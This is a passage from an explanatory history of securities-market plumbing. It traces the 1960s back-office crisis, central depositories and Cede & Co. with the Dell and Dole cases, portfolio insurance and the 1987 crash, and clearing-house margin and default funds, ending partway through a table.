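Every broker faced the same bear market, and most survived. Dean Witter cut its missing securities from $8.6 million in 1968 to $0.9 million in 1970, while duPont's rose from $5.4 million to $19.9 million. In August 1970 Haack estimated that record-keeping problems at five of the ten insolvent firms accounted for more than 90% of the likely cost of liquidating all ten. That estimate covers liquidation costs, so it does not prove that bad records caused each failure.

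Computers did not cause every record-keeping problem. In February 1968, before most firms had automated, the exchange had to send its own staff into Pickard & Co., a small broker with chaotic books. Lehman Brothers botched its computer conversion and survived. At Goodbody, the summer's losses and withdrawals were nearly three times as large as the debts the computer had hidden. Goodbody was also not new to computers. Well before the boom, Time had reported that the firm hoped to be the first to put all its accounting on one computer, and the magazine's *Wall Street Speeding It Up* had called a later system there "trailblazing."

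The House Special Subcommittee on Investigations' *Review of SEC Records of the Demise of Selected Broker-Dealers* (1971) found no common cause and listed underlying problems including operating losses, mismanagement, market decline and back-office trouble. Most likely, bad records weakened many firms, botched conversions to computers made some of them much worse, and the bear market took away the profits that had been covering the damage. It is unknown how many firms dropped their old books too early. The SEC listed that mistake and the hasty, ill-prepared adoption of technology among 14 unsafe practices, but said only that some of the 14 were widespread and others were not.

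### What insiders had foreseen

The earliest warning was also the most detailed. In the 1957 speech to brokers, Pinkerton, an accountant, said that a firm could not easily reduce its investment in computers or its rental payments if business contracted. This was a full warning of the squeeze of 1969 and 1970, though he did not predict its size or date. He also listed running the old and new systems in parallel among the costs of conversion, and said that firms could cut corners only by risking much poorer results. This was a partial warning, because he did not connect a bad conversion with the loss of customers' securities or with bankruptcy. Brokers could reasonably have come away reassured, because he also promised that machines would virtually eliminate processing errors, since the data would be "untouched by human hands."

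By 1969 people were describing the trouble as it happened. Accountants at Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, whose study Wells draws on, reported that firms were abandoning manual records too soon. SEC chairman Hamer Budge said that some efforts to automate had been "counterproductive" in the short run. Both statements came before the large failures of 1970, but after many firms had converted to computers. In a study, the Rand Corporation, a research institute, called the investment small firms needed to automate "prohibitive." It was right about the expense, but three of the five largest brokers also got into serious trouble.

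Insiders mostly failed to foresee the problems with capital. The praise of 1963 may have been fair when trading was light, but nobody revised the judgment in time. In April 1970, six months before Goodbody's collapse, the SEC did urge the exchange to end "improper practices" in applying its capital rule. SEC staff had already worked out how these practices could hide a shortfall. But the exchange carried on as before, and the SEC's legal power to overrule it was unclear.

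A *Wall Street Journal* headline in September 1970 raised a false alarm, saying that back-office problems were likely to recur soon. Trading did surge that winter, and brokers braced for a day in late February when they had to settle two days' trades at once, but it passed without a crisis.

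## Replacing paper certificates with central records

The computers that brokers bought in the late 1960s counted stock certificates, but the certificates still had to move between firms. Bankers and exchange officials ended most of this movement by putting the certificates in one place and leaving them there. Trading at today's volume would be impossible without that change. It also put new intermediaries between investors and the companies they own, and more than forty years later investors were still losing legal rights as a result.

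### Two ways to stop moving paper

Immobilization keeps the certificates in one vault and transfers ownership by book entry, which means changing the figures in accounts. Suppose a depository holds one certificate for 100,000 shares, with 60,000 credited to broker A's account and 40,000 to broker B's. When A sells 5,000 shares to B, the depository changes the figures to 55,000 and 45,000, and the certificate stays in the vault. The company's list of shareholders doesn't change either, because the depository is the listed owner before and after the trade.

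Dematerialization abolishes the certificate and makes the electronic record the security. In practice, it differs from immobilization in whose name is on the company's list of owners. A paper certificate carries its owner's name, so immobilization works only if one registered owner stands in for all investors. An electronic register can change names at almost no cost, so investors can remain on it as owners. Britain and Australia let investors hold electronic shares in their own names. The United States immobilized certificates first, and most American investors still hold shares through the stand-in.

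### From the Central Certificate Service to the Depository Trust Company

The New York Stock Exchange began planning its depository, the Central Certificate Service, in 1964. The service opened in 1969 after what Jaenike remembers as "a number of false starts." Brokers deposited certificates there and could settle with one another by book entry, but the banks would not accept book entries. Pension funds, mutual funds and insurers kept their shares at banks, and most banks paid for a purchase only when they had the certificate in hand, because either the law or the customer required it. Brokers therefore had to withdraw tens of thousands of certificates a day to deliver to banks.

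Banks and brokers disliked each other and spent much of the crisis assigning blame. Ralph Saul of the American Stock Exchange told Walter Wriston, the head of First National City Bank, that Wriston's staff were taking two weeks to transfer certificates, though exchange rules allowed two days. Wriston was sure this was wrong and invited Saul to inspect the operation, where they found that transfers were taking three weeks.

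In September 1969 Saul called for a committee of senior people from the banking and securities industries. The Banking and Securities Industry Committee (BASIC) first met on 11 March 1970. Its members were the heads of the New York and American exchanges and the National Association of Securities Dealers, and the chairmen of three New York banks. Herman Bevis, a retired accountant, ran its staff, which included Jaenike. Congress was considering a federal corporation to take over clearing and custody, and BASIC asked for time to solve the problem privately.

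Consultants had proposed that brokers instead keep accounts directly with each company's transfer agent, but there were hundreds of agents, and few had the equipment or wanted to pay for it. BASIC's staff analyzed thousands of deliveries and concluded by early 1971 that a central depository could replace almost all of them with book entries.

The New York banks then agreed to an awkward compromise: they would accept a book entry from a broker, and the service would immediately have the shares reissued in the name of the bank's nominee and send the bank the new certificate. Certificates still had to be delivered, but brokers were spared the same-day withdrawals, and the banks got used to relying on the depository.

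State laws were another obstacle. Many states required a stock exchange to own any securities depository. Many also required insurers and mutual funds to take physical delivery before paying, or to keep their securities within the state. BASIC lobbied state legislatures to change these laws. It also persuaded the exchange to give up the service, which became the Depository Trust Company (DTC), owned by banks and brokers, on 11 May 1973. DTC started with 21 banks and 244 brokers, and made about 50,000 book-entry deliveries on a busy day.

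### One owner on the register

DTC registers the shares it holds in the name of Cede & Co., a nominee that holds title on someone else's behalf. The arrangement is often called a legal fiction because Cede has no stake of its own in the companies, but it has legal effect for some purposes. Laster (2015), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* that the register of a Delaware public company usually shows Cede as the biggest shareholder. One estimate put DTC's holdings at about three-quarters of the shares in public companies.

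An investor who buys through a broker has a claim on the broker, which in turn has a claim on DTC. DTC holds the shares in "fungible bulk," so no specific share belongs to any one broker or investor. Dividends and votes are worth as much as before, but they reach the investor through these intermediaries.

Before DTC existed, brokers had long held customers' shares in the firm's own name, an arrangement known as street name. Institutions had also used nominees extensively since the 1930s to avoid the paperwork that companies demanded from trustees. DTC added another layer beneath the brokers and banks.

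A company can get a list of the banks and brokers that hold its shares at DTC within minutes. It cannot always learn which investors own those shares, because investors may tell their brokers to withhold their names. *Modernizing Shareholder Communication* (Chandoha, 2026) reports that at 70 companies, investors who withheld their names made up 44% of the accounts and held 68% of the shares. The SEC's early studies found that 8% to 12% of investors who held shares in street name (through a bank or broker) objected to having their names disclosed. Chandoha attributes the growth mainly to brokers' confusing forms and default settings. But Chandoha also argues for making all the names available, and the paper comes from a firm that companies pay to solicit votes.

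### How five Dell investors lost a right by holding still

In February 2013 the computer maker Dell agreed to a buyout led by its founder, who raised the price that summer to $13.75 a share plus a special dividend. Delaware law lets a stockholder who opposes such a merger ask a court to determine the fair value of the shares, a remedy called appraisal. The holder of record must demand the appraisal and then hold the shares continuously until the merger takes effect. Five institutions with at least 922,975 shares wanted an appraisal.

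The institutions held their shares through two banks, JP Morgan and Bank of New York Mellon, so Cede made the demand on their behalf in July. DTC then had to keep these shares apart to avoid handing them in for the merger price with all the others, so it asked Dell's transfer agent to print paper certificates for them in Cede's name.

DTC stores paper certificates only for members that rent a vault there. Neither bank did, so DTC delivered the certificates to them. Both banks had a policy of keeping certificates only in the names of their own nominees, so they sent the paper back to the transfer agent, which reissued it to nominees such as Kane & Co. and Hare & Co. Dell's register now showed that Cede had given up the shares before the merger closed. The institutions lost their right to appraisal, although they had sold nothing and had taken no part in the transfers.

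As Laster described them, the steps were ordinary precautions, and the loss came from combining them. DTC adopted its procedure after a 1995 Delaware ruling held companies responsible for ensuring that nobody surrendered such shares by mistake. The banks' policy protected them against theft and simplified audits and insurance.

Laster ruled for Dell because earlier decisions required it, but he argued for a different rule. Federal securities law ignores Cede and treats DTC's member banks and brokers as the holders of record. If Delaware had done the same, the institutions would have kept their rights, because their banks never changed.

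### Votes that went astray

The fund manager T. Rowe Price also opposed the Dell merger, but its funds and clients ended up voting for it. *In re Appraisal of Dell Inc* (Laster, 2016) traces how the votes were cast. Cede passed its voting rights to DTC's members through a single document, the omnibus proxy. State Street, one of those members, had authorized a company called Broadridge to collect and cast its customers' votes. T. Rowe sent its instructions to Broadridge through another firm, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS).

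T. Rowe's computer system automatically filled in a vote for any merger that management supported. In July 2013 the staff changed the vote on the Dell merger to "against," and they checked three times that the instruction still stood as Dell postponed the meeting. On 4 September the ISS system created a new record for the rescheduled meeting, which deleted the old instruction. T. Rowe's system filled in "for" again, nobody checked, and Broadridge cast those votes. Delaware denies appraisal on shares that the holder of record voted in favor of the merger, so T. Rowe's funds and clients were left with the merger price. About 30 million shares were at stake, according to a note published with Hoffman (2015), in *Investors Challenging Dell Deal Hit a Clog in the 'Proxy Plumbing'*.

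Laster later attributed this loss to the complexity of the depository system, which is only partly fair. The error came from default settings that T. Rowe used to handle many meetings, and a fund on Dell's own register could have made the same mistake. But a system with fewer links would have had fewer records that could replace one another.

Lending creates another kind of mismatch. Suppose a broker's customers own 1,000 shares of a company and the broker lends 100 of them to a short seller, who sells them. DTC now credits the broker with 900 shares, while the customers' statements still add up to 1,000. The buyer also expects to vote the 100 shares. If every customer votes, the broker receives 1,000 votes but can cast only 900, and because the shares are pooled, nobody can tell which customers' votes should be dropped. Chandoha writes that such errors were not well understood when the SEC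 adopted the present disclosure rules in 1986.

### Dole Food: 49 million claims on 37 million shares

The largest mismatch on record in a Delaware court between shares claimed and shares eligible came to light when Dole Food stockholders tried to collect a settlement. Dole went private on 1 November 2013 at $13.50 a share. Stockholders sued, and in December 2015 the parties settled for a further $2.74 a share plus interest. *In re Dole Food Company, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Laster, 2017) reports that investors unconnected with the defendants had held 54,084,157 shares. Holders of 17,290,399 of these had brought a separate appraisal case, which left 36,793,758 shares in the class. The administrator received claims that looked valid for 49,164,415 shares, which was 12,370,657, or about a third, more than the class contained.

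Two investors could each hold proper evidence of owning the same share, even though no extra shares existed. This could happen in two main ways.

- **Unsettled trades.** Settlement then took three business days, and more than 32 million Dole shares changed hands in the last three days before the merger closed. DTC's ledger did not yet reflect all of those trades. The firm credited with the shares could file a claim, and so could the investor who had just bought them.
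- **Borrowed shares.** On 31 October short sellers had sold about 2.9 million shares that they had borrowed. The buyers could claim the settlement money, and so could the lenders, who often did not know that their broker had lent their shares.

The administrator rechecked the claims and compared the largest with DTC's list, but this removed only 48,758 shares from the excess. It then wrote to 127 banks and brokers, and 18 replied. Tracing every trade would have required records from more than 800 firms and perhaps their customers. Dividing the money among all the claimants would have sent a quarter of it to people not entitled to it. Laster instead let DTC distribute the settlement the same way it had distributed the merger price, for a basic fee of $2,250, and left the banks and brokers to resolve disputes among their own customers.

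In a footnote, Laster called the problem "an unintended consequence" of the federal policy of immobilization. Late settlement would also have caused trouble with paper certificates. Jaenike recalls that in the 1960s brokers' late deliveries sent millions of dollars of dividends to the wrong people every quarter. But the old register at least named many individual owners, while Dole's listed Cede as the holder of most of the shares. Faster settlement has since shortened the delay without eliminating it. More than half of the 32 million shares traded on the final day, so even a one-day cycle would have left those trades unsettled at the close.

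### What insiders expected

In 1970, bankers and brokers outside New York feared that a central depository would become a New York monopoly and drive them out of business. BASIC reassured them by proposing a network of linked depositories, and Chicago, San Francisco and Philadelphia got their own. By the 1990s these had too little business to survive alone and transferred it to DTC, now the only domestic depository. The critics were right about the monopoly, but it came about through economies of scale rather than the scheme to ruin regional firms that they suspected.

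Early users and companies also worried that DTC would slow down voting, since proxy forms would have to pass through one more intermediary. The worry was reasonable, because the Central Certificate Service had been collecting its members' votes itself and hiring temporary clerks every spring to do it. DTC responded with the omnibus proxy, which removed it from the mailing chain from 1 January 1975. By the rule set out earlier, this was a false alarm, but only because DTC acted on it. The omnibus proxy later became the first step in the process that cast T. Rowe's vote the wrong way.

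In June 1975 Congress ordered the SEC to study the registration of shares in names other than the owner's. The SEC's final report of December 1976 (resubmitted to the agency by the law firm Dechert, 2010) identified three possible harms. Companies and investors would communicate less directly. Regulators would find it harder to see who owned what. And some companies might escape federal rules that apply only above a certain number of holders of record, because a nominee counts as one holder however many owners it represents.

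The staff's survey of the system in the busy spring of 1976 drew answers from more than 23,000 shareholders, 159 companies, 118 brokers and 149 banks. Only 7.5% of the shareholders had a complaint, and about three-quarters of each of the other groups called the system satisfactory. Investors who held through intermediaries got their voting papers somewhat later than registered holders, but around 95% had them at least eleven days before the meeting. The SEC concluded that the remaining problems came from failures by individual brokers and companies and were not evidence of "systemic weaknesses". Officials had said much the same about the paperwork backlog in 1968.

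The survey mostly measured the delivery of mail, and its evidence on that supported the SEC, but its evidence on voting was less reassuring. Exchange rules allowed brokers to vote on routine matters for customers who sent no instructions, provided they changed the vote if a customer replied later. Among the brokers who voted this way, 24% stopped accepting customers' replies before the meeting. The SEC treated this as a misunderstanding of the rules and asked the exchanges to clear it up. Read as a forecast that the system had no structural fault, the SEC's 1976 conclusion was wrong.

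The same report came close to predicting the Dell institutions' problem. The SEC saw that a depository would gather many holders under "a single nominee name," and its staff recommended looking through that name to the firms behind it. Federal rules now do so. But the staff were thinking of federal thresholds, and state courts continued to treat Cede as the stockholder. The report therefore identified the right cause but warned of a different harm. Corporate lawyers could have made the connection, since Delaware courts had held since at least 1945 that a company need recognize only its holders of record.

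Insiders did not foresee the excess claims at Dole. None of the three harms that the SEC listed in 1976 involved two investors claiming one share. An advisory committee that reported to the SEC in 1982 expected nominee ownership to keep growing and was not unduly alarmed. Companies later complained more, and Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked the SEC to re-examine the system in its *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Shareholder Communications* (2004). Their concern was still communication with investors.

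### Replacements that failed

The London Stock Exchange spent years on TAURUS, a system meant to abolish share certificates. An early design had one central register, but the registrars who kept companies' shareholder lists objected that it would take away their business. The exchange accommodated them with a more complicated design, then bought a software package and rewrote much of it to fit. The exchange cancelled the project in March 1993, and its chief executive, Peter Rawlins, resigned. It had spent about £75 million, and the firms preparing to use the system had spent far more. The Bank of England then led the development of CREST, a simpler system that opened in 1996 and left paper certificates optional.

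The registrars were defending their income and did not forecast a failure, so their objection does not count as a warning. It may even have contributed to the failure of TAURUS, because the compromises made to satisfy them made the system more complex.

The Australian exchange, ASX, already had electronic shares and a working settlement system called CHESS. In 2017 it decided to replace CHESS with software built on a blockchain, a ledger that several parties keep matching copies of. ASX repeatedly postponed the launch. Computershare, a large registrar, complained that ASX was using the project to move into registrars' business, and brokers asked for more time to prepare. In November 2022, after a review by the consultancy Accenture found serious problems with the design, ASX stopped work and wrote off about A$250 million. It later chose a more conventional product, to be installed in stages.

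The Australian brokers gave a partial warning, because they doubted the timetable more than the design. ASX told investors in February 2022 that the project was on track. Australia's securities regulator sued it in 2024, alleging that the statement was misleading.

DTC has adopted the same technology more cautiously. In December 2025 the SEC's staff cleared it to run a three-year trial that lets member firms hold some of their positions as tokens, which are entries on a blockchain. DTC planned to start the service in the second half of 2026. The trial covers shares in large companies, some exchange-traded funds and US government debt. In the Dole opinion, Laster had suggested that a distributed ledger might solve the ownership problem by keeping one complete and current list of stockholders. DTC's tokens do not provide such a list, because they record a member firm's claim on DTC and the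 underlying shares remain in the name of Cede & Co.

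## Automated hedging and the crash of 1987

Because share certificates were kept in a vault, an institution could trade hundreds of stocks in a day without moving paper. In the 1980s, pension funds and other large investors began using formulas to decide when to make such trades. On Monday, 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. Some of the heaviest selling came from funds following rules meant to protect them from a falling market.

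### A rule that sells as prices fall

Portfolio insurance is a rule that tells a fund to sell stock, or contracts tied to stock, as prices fall, so that its losses stop near a chosen floor. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, developed the idea and sold it through their firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates. A fund could get similar protection from a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, but exchange-listed puts ran for short periods, and the SEC limited how many one investor could hold (Jacobs 1997, *Capital Ideas and Market Realities*). Leland and Rubinstein's rule imitated a put by trading the stock or contracts instead.

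Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. The $20 million difference is its cushion. A simple version of the rule has the fund hold three times its cushion in stock, or $60 million, and the other $40 million in cash. If stocks fall 10%, its stock is worth $54 million, the fund $94 million and the cushion $14 million. The rule now calls for only $42 million of stock, so the fund must sell $12 million into a falling market. If stocks rose 10% instead, it would have to buy $12 million.

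One fund can do this unnoticed. If many funds do it, their selling may push prices down another 5%. The fund's $42 million of stock is then worth $39.9 million, its cushion is $11.9 million, and it must sell a further $4.2 million. The rule also depends on the fund being able to sell as prices fall. If stocks dropped by a third before it could sell anything, it would lose its whole cushion.

Bargain hunters could stop the spiral, but they cannot easily tell whether others are selling because of bad news about the companies or only following a formula, so cautious buyers lower their bids in case the news is bad. Gerard Gennotte and Leland, one of the strategy's inventors, modeled this in 1990, after the crash. According to Jacobs, they found that if funds holding 5% of the market were insured, prices could, in the model's extreme cases, fall 30% when nobody knew that the selling was mechanical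 and only 1% when everybody did.

### Two markets joined by computer

Most portfolio insurers sold stock-index futures instead of stock. These are contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, and they traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Selling one contract was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of stocks, and some insurers had no authority to trade their clients' shares.

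The selling reached New York through index arbitrage. If the index stands at 300 and heavy selling pushes the future down to 296, a trader can buy the future, sell the stocks in the index and lock in most of the difference. These trades pull the two prices back together by lifting the future and lowering the stocks. The New York Stock Exchange's order-routing computer, DOT, made this practical by sending orders for a whole basket of stocks to the trading floor at once, where the specialist, or dealer, responsible for each stock filled them. DOT carried about 15,000 orders from such basket trades on a normal day in 1987 and more than 61,000 on 19 October, according to testimony by the exchange.

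The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash for President Reagan. It put the assets under portfolio insurance at $60 billion to $90 billion, more than four times the amount at the start of 1987. It also found that pension managers who adopted the strategy typically bought more stock in the rising market, because they expected the rule to get them out in time. Their buying helped raise the prices from which the market later fell.

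### Four days in October

The decline began on Wednesday, 14 October, after the government reported a larger trade deficit than investors had expected and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for takeovers. The table uses the task force's figures to show how the insurers' selling grew.

| Day | Change in the Dow (points) | Futures sold by portfolio insurers ($ billion) | Stock sold in index arbitrage ($ billion) |
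|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Friday 16 October | −108 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Monday 19 October | −508 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. Under a typical insurance model, a fall of that size meant selling more than a fifth of a portfolio's stock, so the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion, so they still had at least $8 billion to sell. One client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining stock on Monday.

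Other traders could work this out too, and some trading firms sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices. A few mutual funds also had to sell because their customers were withdrawing money.

Many New York stocks did not open for an hour on Monday, so the published index still included Friday's prices and made futures look far cheaper than they were. Arbitrageurs sold stock through DOT to profit from the gap, part of which came from these stale prices. When they discovered this, they rushed to buy futures, and the market rallied for about an hour before the insurers' selling ended the rally. One institution sold stock in 13 waves of almost $100 million each.

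After 2 p.m. DOT, the computer link that had carried the selling to New York, was running so late that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. That briefly relieved the stock market, but it also took buyers out of the futures market, where prices sank 20 points below the index. The discount frightened potential stock buyers. Both markets then fell separately, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

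John Phelan, the exchange's chairman during the crash, recalled in *October 1987, A Retrospective* (2007) that the exchange had been tripling its capacity to 600 million shares a day and expected to finish in 1989 or 1990. On 19 October 1987, investors traded 604 million shares. As in the 1960s, the exchange had planned for roughly the right volume but misjudged when it would come.

Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of stock and futures that Monday, a small fraction of the amount their formulas required. Many could not sell in time, and their clients' portfolios fell well below the promised floors.

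On Tuesday morning, late margin payments and rumors about clearing houses added to the fear, and the futures price dropped to a level that implied a Dow of about 1,400. At 12:15 p.m. the CME suspended trading. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. Companies finally turned the market by announcing share buybacks, and the Dow closed up 102 points.

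### What insiders had said

In Derivatives Strategy's *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000), the transcript of a panel discussion, Rubinstein recalled that when he and Leland were starting to develop portfolio insurance in 1976, one of them asked the other what would happen "if everybody wants to do this." He said he had expected the strategy to make prices more volatile but had not expected a crash.

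Two earlier episodes foreshadowed the crash. Stocks fell sharply on 11 and 12 September 1986, and on 23 January 1987 the Dow dropped 114 points in little more than an hour. Four days later John Dingell, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the SEC, wrote to the agency that program trading was "rapidly destabilizing our capital markets." His warning was partial because he blamed the arbitrageurs, who passed selling pressure from one market to the other, and not the portfolio insurers, who created much of that pressure in October.

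SEC commissioner Cox (1987) answered such critics in a speech on 21 February, *The Uncertain Future of Market Confidence*. He pointed out that the Dow's twenty largest one-day percentage changes had all happened more than fifty years earlier, and he blamed January's plunge on nervous investors, not computer programs. Some analysts feared that program traders could set off a fall without a recovery. Cox thought this was unlikely and would become less likely as traders learned that "there is money on the other side of a market swing." His reassurance counts as a miss because it depended on buyers who were mostly absent on 19 October. He had relied on several studies that found no rise in volatility. Just after the crash, Phelan said it would put an end to "those esoteric studies," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Index Futures-Stock Link Spurs Volatility*.

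The SEC's staff gave a more mixed message. Their study of the September 1986 decline blamed a change in investors' view of the economy. It found that futures strategies had added little to the size of the decline but might have squeezed it into a shorter time, according to *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*. Yet *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2016) notes that the SEC also published a description of a cascade of portfolio insurance sales some months before the crash. This description was a full warning because it named both the risk and the mechanism, but anyone who also read the staff's verdict on September 1986 had little reason to act quickly.

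Two months before the crash, a working paper by the economist Sanford Grossman explained why so few buyers would step in during the cascade. It dealt with dynamic hedging, the technical name for strategies like portfolio insurance. When funds buy real put options, the price of puts rises, so potential buyers can see how many investors want protection and set money aside to trade with them. When funds imitate puts with private formulas, potential buyers can't see those plans in prices and keep too little money ready. The paper was a full warning and the best one on the mechanism, although it gave no date.

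Jacobs, a money manager, had debated Rubinstein since the early 1980s. The early objection he described in detail at the 2000 discussion was that the strategy was expensive, as a simulation going back to 1928 had shown, while its sellers were advertising extra returns. That was useful advice to a pension fund but did not predict a crash, so on that evidence Jacobs gave only a partial warning. A text from the period in which he described the selling spiral would make it a full one.

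Phelan is often credited with warning of a "meltdown." In his 2007 account, he uses the word for the crash itself and quotes no earlier warning. He does write that the exchange had noticed by 1985 that big institutions were using portfolio insurance, and that before the crash it had commissioned a study of program trading from Nicholas Katzenbach, a former US attorney general, which was finished in December 1987. Phelan was plainly worried, but without a dated statement of what he expected, we cannot judge how accurate his warning was. The word was already in use by the day of the crash, when, according to Kyle and Obizhaeva, academics were holding a conference on a possible "market meltdown" caused by portfolio insurance.

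Grossman wanted insurers to publicize what they would have to trade at each market level. Steve Wunsch of the brokerage Kidder, Peabody similarly suggested that Leland O'Brien Rubinstein print its planned futures trades in the *Wall Street Journal*. Rubinstein, who gave no date for this, said that the firm considered the idea seriously but feared that people would blame the announcement if the market moved. The firm also tried to tell the market about a trade a couple of hours ahead but found that rules forbade it. Critics argued that other traders would sell first and make the fall worse. The October crash gave this argument some support, since the firms that sold ahead of the insurers had guessed that the insurers would sell.

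### Could so little selling do so much?

After the crash, Leland and Rubinstein argued that portfolio insurance was too small to have caused it. The insurers' sales on 19 October came to 0.2% of the value of all American stocks, and it seemed absurd to both men that sales of this size could lower prices by 20% in one of the world's most liquid markets.

Kyle and Obizhaeva replied that the sales should be compared with normal trading, not with all the shares in existence. They also argued that a busy market is more sensitive than a quiet one to an order for a given fraction of a day's volume. By their estimate, an order for about 0.13% of a day's volume in the whole market is as unusual as an order for 30% in a single stock, which is large but not extraordinary. The insurers' sales came to 67%. Their formula, fitted to more than 400,000 orders in individual stocks, predicts that selling on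 that scale would cause a fall of 17%, while the conventional approach predicts 0.6%. The actual decline was 32%. The formula is rough, and it predicts a fall in 1929 nearly twice as large as the real one. Kyle had also worked for Brady's task force. Even so, their work shows that the 0.2% figure doesn't settle the question.

The futures industry argued that the selling was widespread. A CME committee's *Final Report* (1988) said that it had hit both markets at once and had not started in Chicago. William Brodsky, who ran the CME in 1987, said at the 2000 discussion that people "were just dumping stock on the market" for reasons unrelated to portfolio insurance. London's fall of 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, partly supports him. So does the task force's count of large institutions' trades on the New York exchange, which shows that mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of stock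 that day and portfolio insurers sold $1.7 billion. But the mutual funds also bought $1.9 billion, and the insurers only $0.4 billion, so the insurers' net sales were about six times the mutual funds'. Other pension funds were net buyers.

### Regulators disagree

The SEC regulated stocks and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated futures, so the dispute over what caused the crash was also about who should be in charge. In its final report, the CFTC (1988) found no empirical support for the cascade theory, which held that selling by portfolio insurers and index arbitrage had driven prices down in a spiral, and called it "a persistent assertion." SEC chairman Ruder (1988) told Congress that institutions selling stock were the largest direct factor in Monday's opening decline, and that panic and a lack of buyers accounted for most of the rest. He also proposed that the SEC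 become the dominant market regulator, while Brady's task force favored giving the Federal Reserve authority over cross-market issues.

The conflicting studies of the crash had been compared to *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses contradict one another. In the bibliography *October 19*, SEC commissioner Grundfest (1988) joked that Zatoichi, the blind samurai, might be a better comparison. By 1993 the cascade was perhaps the most widely held explanation, according to the Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), but the agencies never settled the matter. The cascade explains the speed and depth of the fall better than how it began. Stocks rallied on Tuesday while futures trading was suspended, which is some evidence for the cascade, but the buybacks that companies were already announcing may also have contributed.

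The argument revived when the Dow fell 190 points on 13 October 1989 and many people blamed program trading. Phelan had previously told investors to get used to program trading, but now said he would favor letting the SEC stop it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Chief Backs SEC Control Over Program Trading*. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment was still reporting that technology had linked the markets while the law kept their regulators separate.

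### The first circuit breakers

The regulators did agree on a way to interrupt a fall. According to Financial History (2018), Ruder had suggested two weeks before the crash that a brief trading halt might be wise in a disorderly collapse. When reporters asked him about it again on 19 October, he replied that "anything is possible." Reports spread that day that the exchange might close, and the Dow then lost another 100 points. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, so it matters that they know the rules in advance.

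The task force recommended circuit breakers, rules that halt or slow trading when prices move too far, coordinated across stocks, futures and options. In February 1988 the New York exchange barred index arbitrage through its order system on days when the Dow moved 50 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Chief Backs Single Overseer for Securities Markets*. In June, Gould (1988), a Treasury official, warned Congress that narrow limits would shut markets often and do more harm than good. The New York exchange and the CME agreed on wide limits. From October 1988, a 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two.

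The October 1989 drop was too small to trigger them. Under pressure from investors, the exchange asked brokers to stop program trading voluntarily. Phelan recalled making several such requests that year. Brokers honored the first for two weeks, the second for ten days, the third for two days and the fourth for a few hours.

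## Clearing houses, margin calls and payments under stress

By the morning of Tuesday, 20 October 1987, the fall in prices had raised the question of who could pay their losses. Every dollar lost on futures the day before was owed to another trader, and the money had to pass through a clearing house, much of it before trading reopened.

### One large risk in place of many

Suppose firm A owes B $10 million, B owes C $10 million, and C owes A $9 million. If A goes bankrupt, B may lose its $10 million and be unable to pay C. If a clearing house becomes the counterparty to all three firms and nets their debts, A owes it $1 million, it owes C $1 million, and B owes nothing. Total payments fall from $29 million to $2 million. If A then fails, the clearing house loses at most $1 million. Among ten firms, the same arrangement replaces up to 45 relationships between pairs of firms with ten, one between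 each firm and the clearing house.

All ten firms now depend on one clearing house. It has no stake in whether prices rise or fall, since every contract it has with a buyer matches one with a seller. But it must pay the winners whether or not the losers have paid. *Central Clearing and Liquidity* (Powell, 2017), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor who later became its chair, distinguishes credit risk from liquidity risk. Credit risk is the risk that a failed member's margin and the clearing house's other funds won't cover the loss. Liquidity risk is the risk that the clearing house has enough assets but can't turn them into cash by the deadline. Powell said that the liquidity risk is sometimes far larger than the credit risk.

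Ben Bernanke, then an academic economist and later chair of the Federal Reserve, compared the clearing house to a bank and to an insurance company in *Clearing and Settlement during the Crash* (1990). An insurer can afford to pay for house fires because they seldom happen all at once, but a market crash can hit many of a clearing house's members at the same time.

### From price move to payment deadline

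A futures trader posts a deposit, called initial margin, when opening a position. The clearing house then collects each day's losses from the losers and pays them to the winners, in payments called variation margin. Suppose a clearing member, a firm that deals directly with the clearing house, holds stock-index futures worth $200 million and has posted $10 million in initial margin. If prices fall 4% on Monday, the member loses $8 million and must pay it before the market opens on Tuesday. When prices are moving fast, the clearing house can also demand payment during the day, usually due within an hour.

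If the position belongs to a customer, such as a pension fund, the clearing house asks the member for payment, the member asks the customer, and the customer tells its bank to pay. As Powell described it, the money then goes from the customer's bank to the member's bank, then to the bank that handles the clearing house's settlements, and then to the clearing house. If everyone waited for the money to arrive before passing it on, the payment would often be late. So the member pays before its customer has paid, and the settlement bank credits the clearing house before the member's money arrives. These early payments are loans that last only a few hours, and in 1987 many were made under arrangements that a bank was free to withdraw.

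### When a member cannot pay

If the member misses the $8 million call, the clearing house still pays the winners, takes over the position, now worth $192 million, and starts to sell it. If the price drops to $180 million before it finishes, the total loss is $20 million. The clearing house charges the loss to a series of funds in a fixed order, known as the default waterfall. The table below shows a typical order, though details differ between clearing houses. It assumes nine surviving members, and its last column shows what happens if the position falls to $160 million.

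| Source of money, in order of use | Available ($ million) | Used for a $20 million loss | Used for a $40 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed member's margin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Failed member's share of the common fund | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clearing house's own capital | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surviving members' shares of the common fund | 18 | 7 | 18 |
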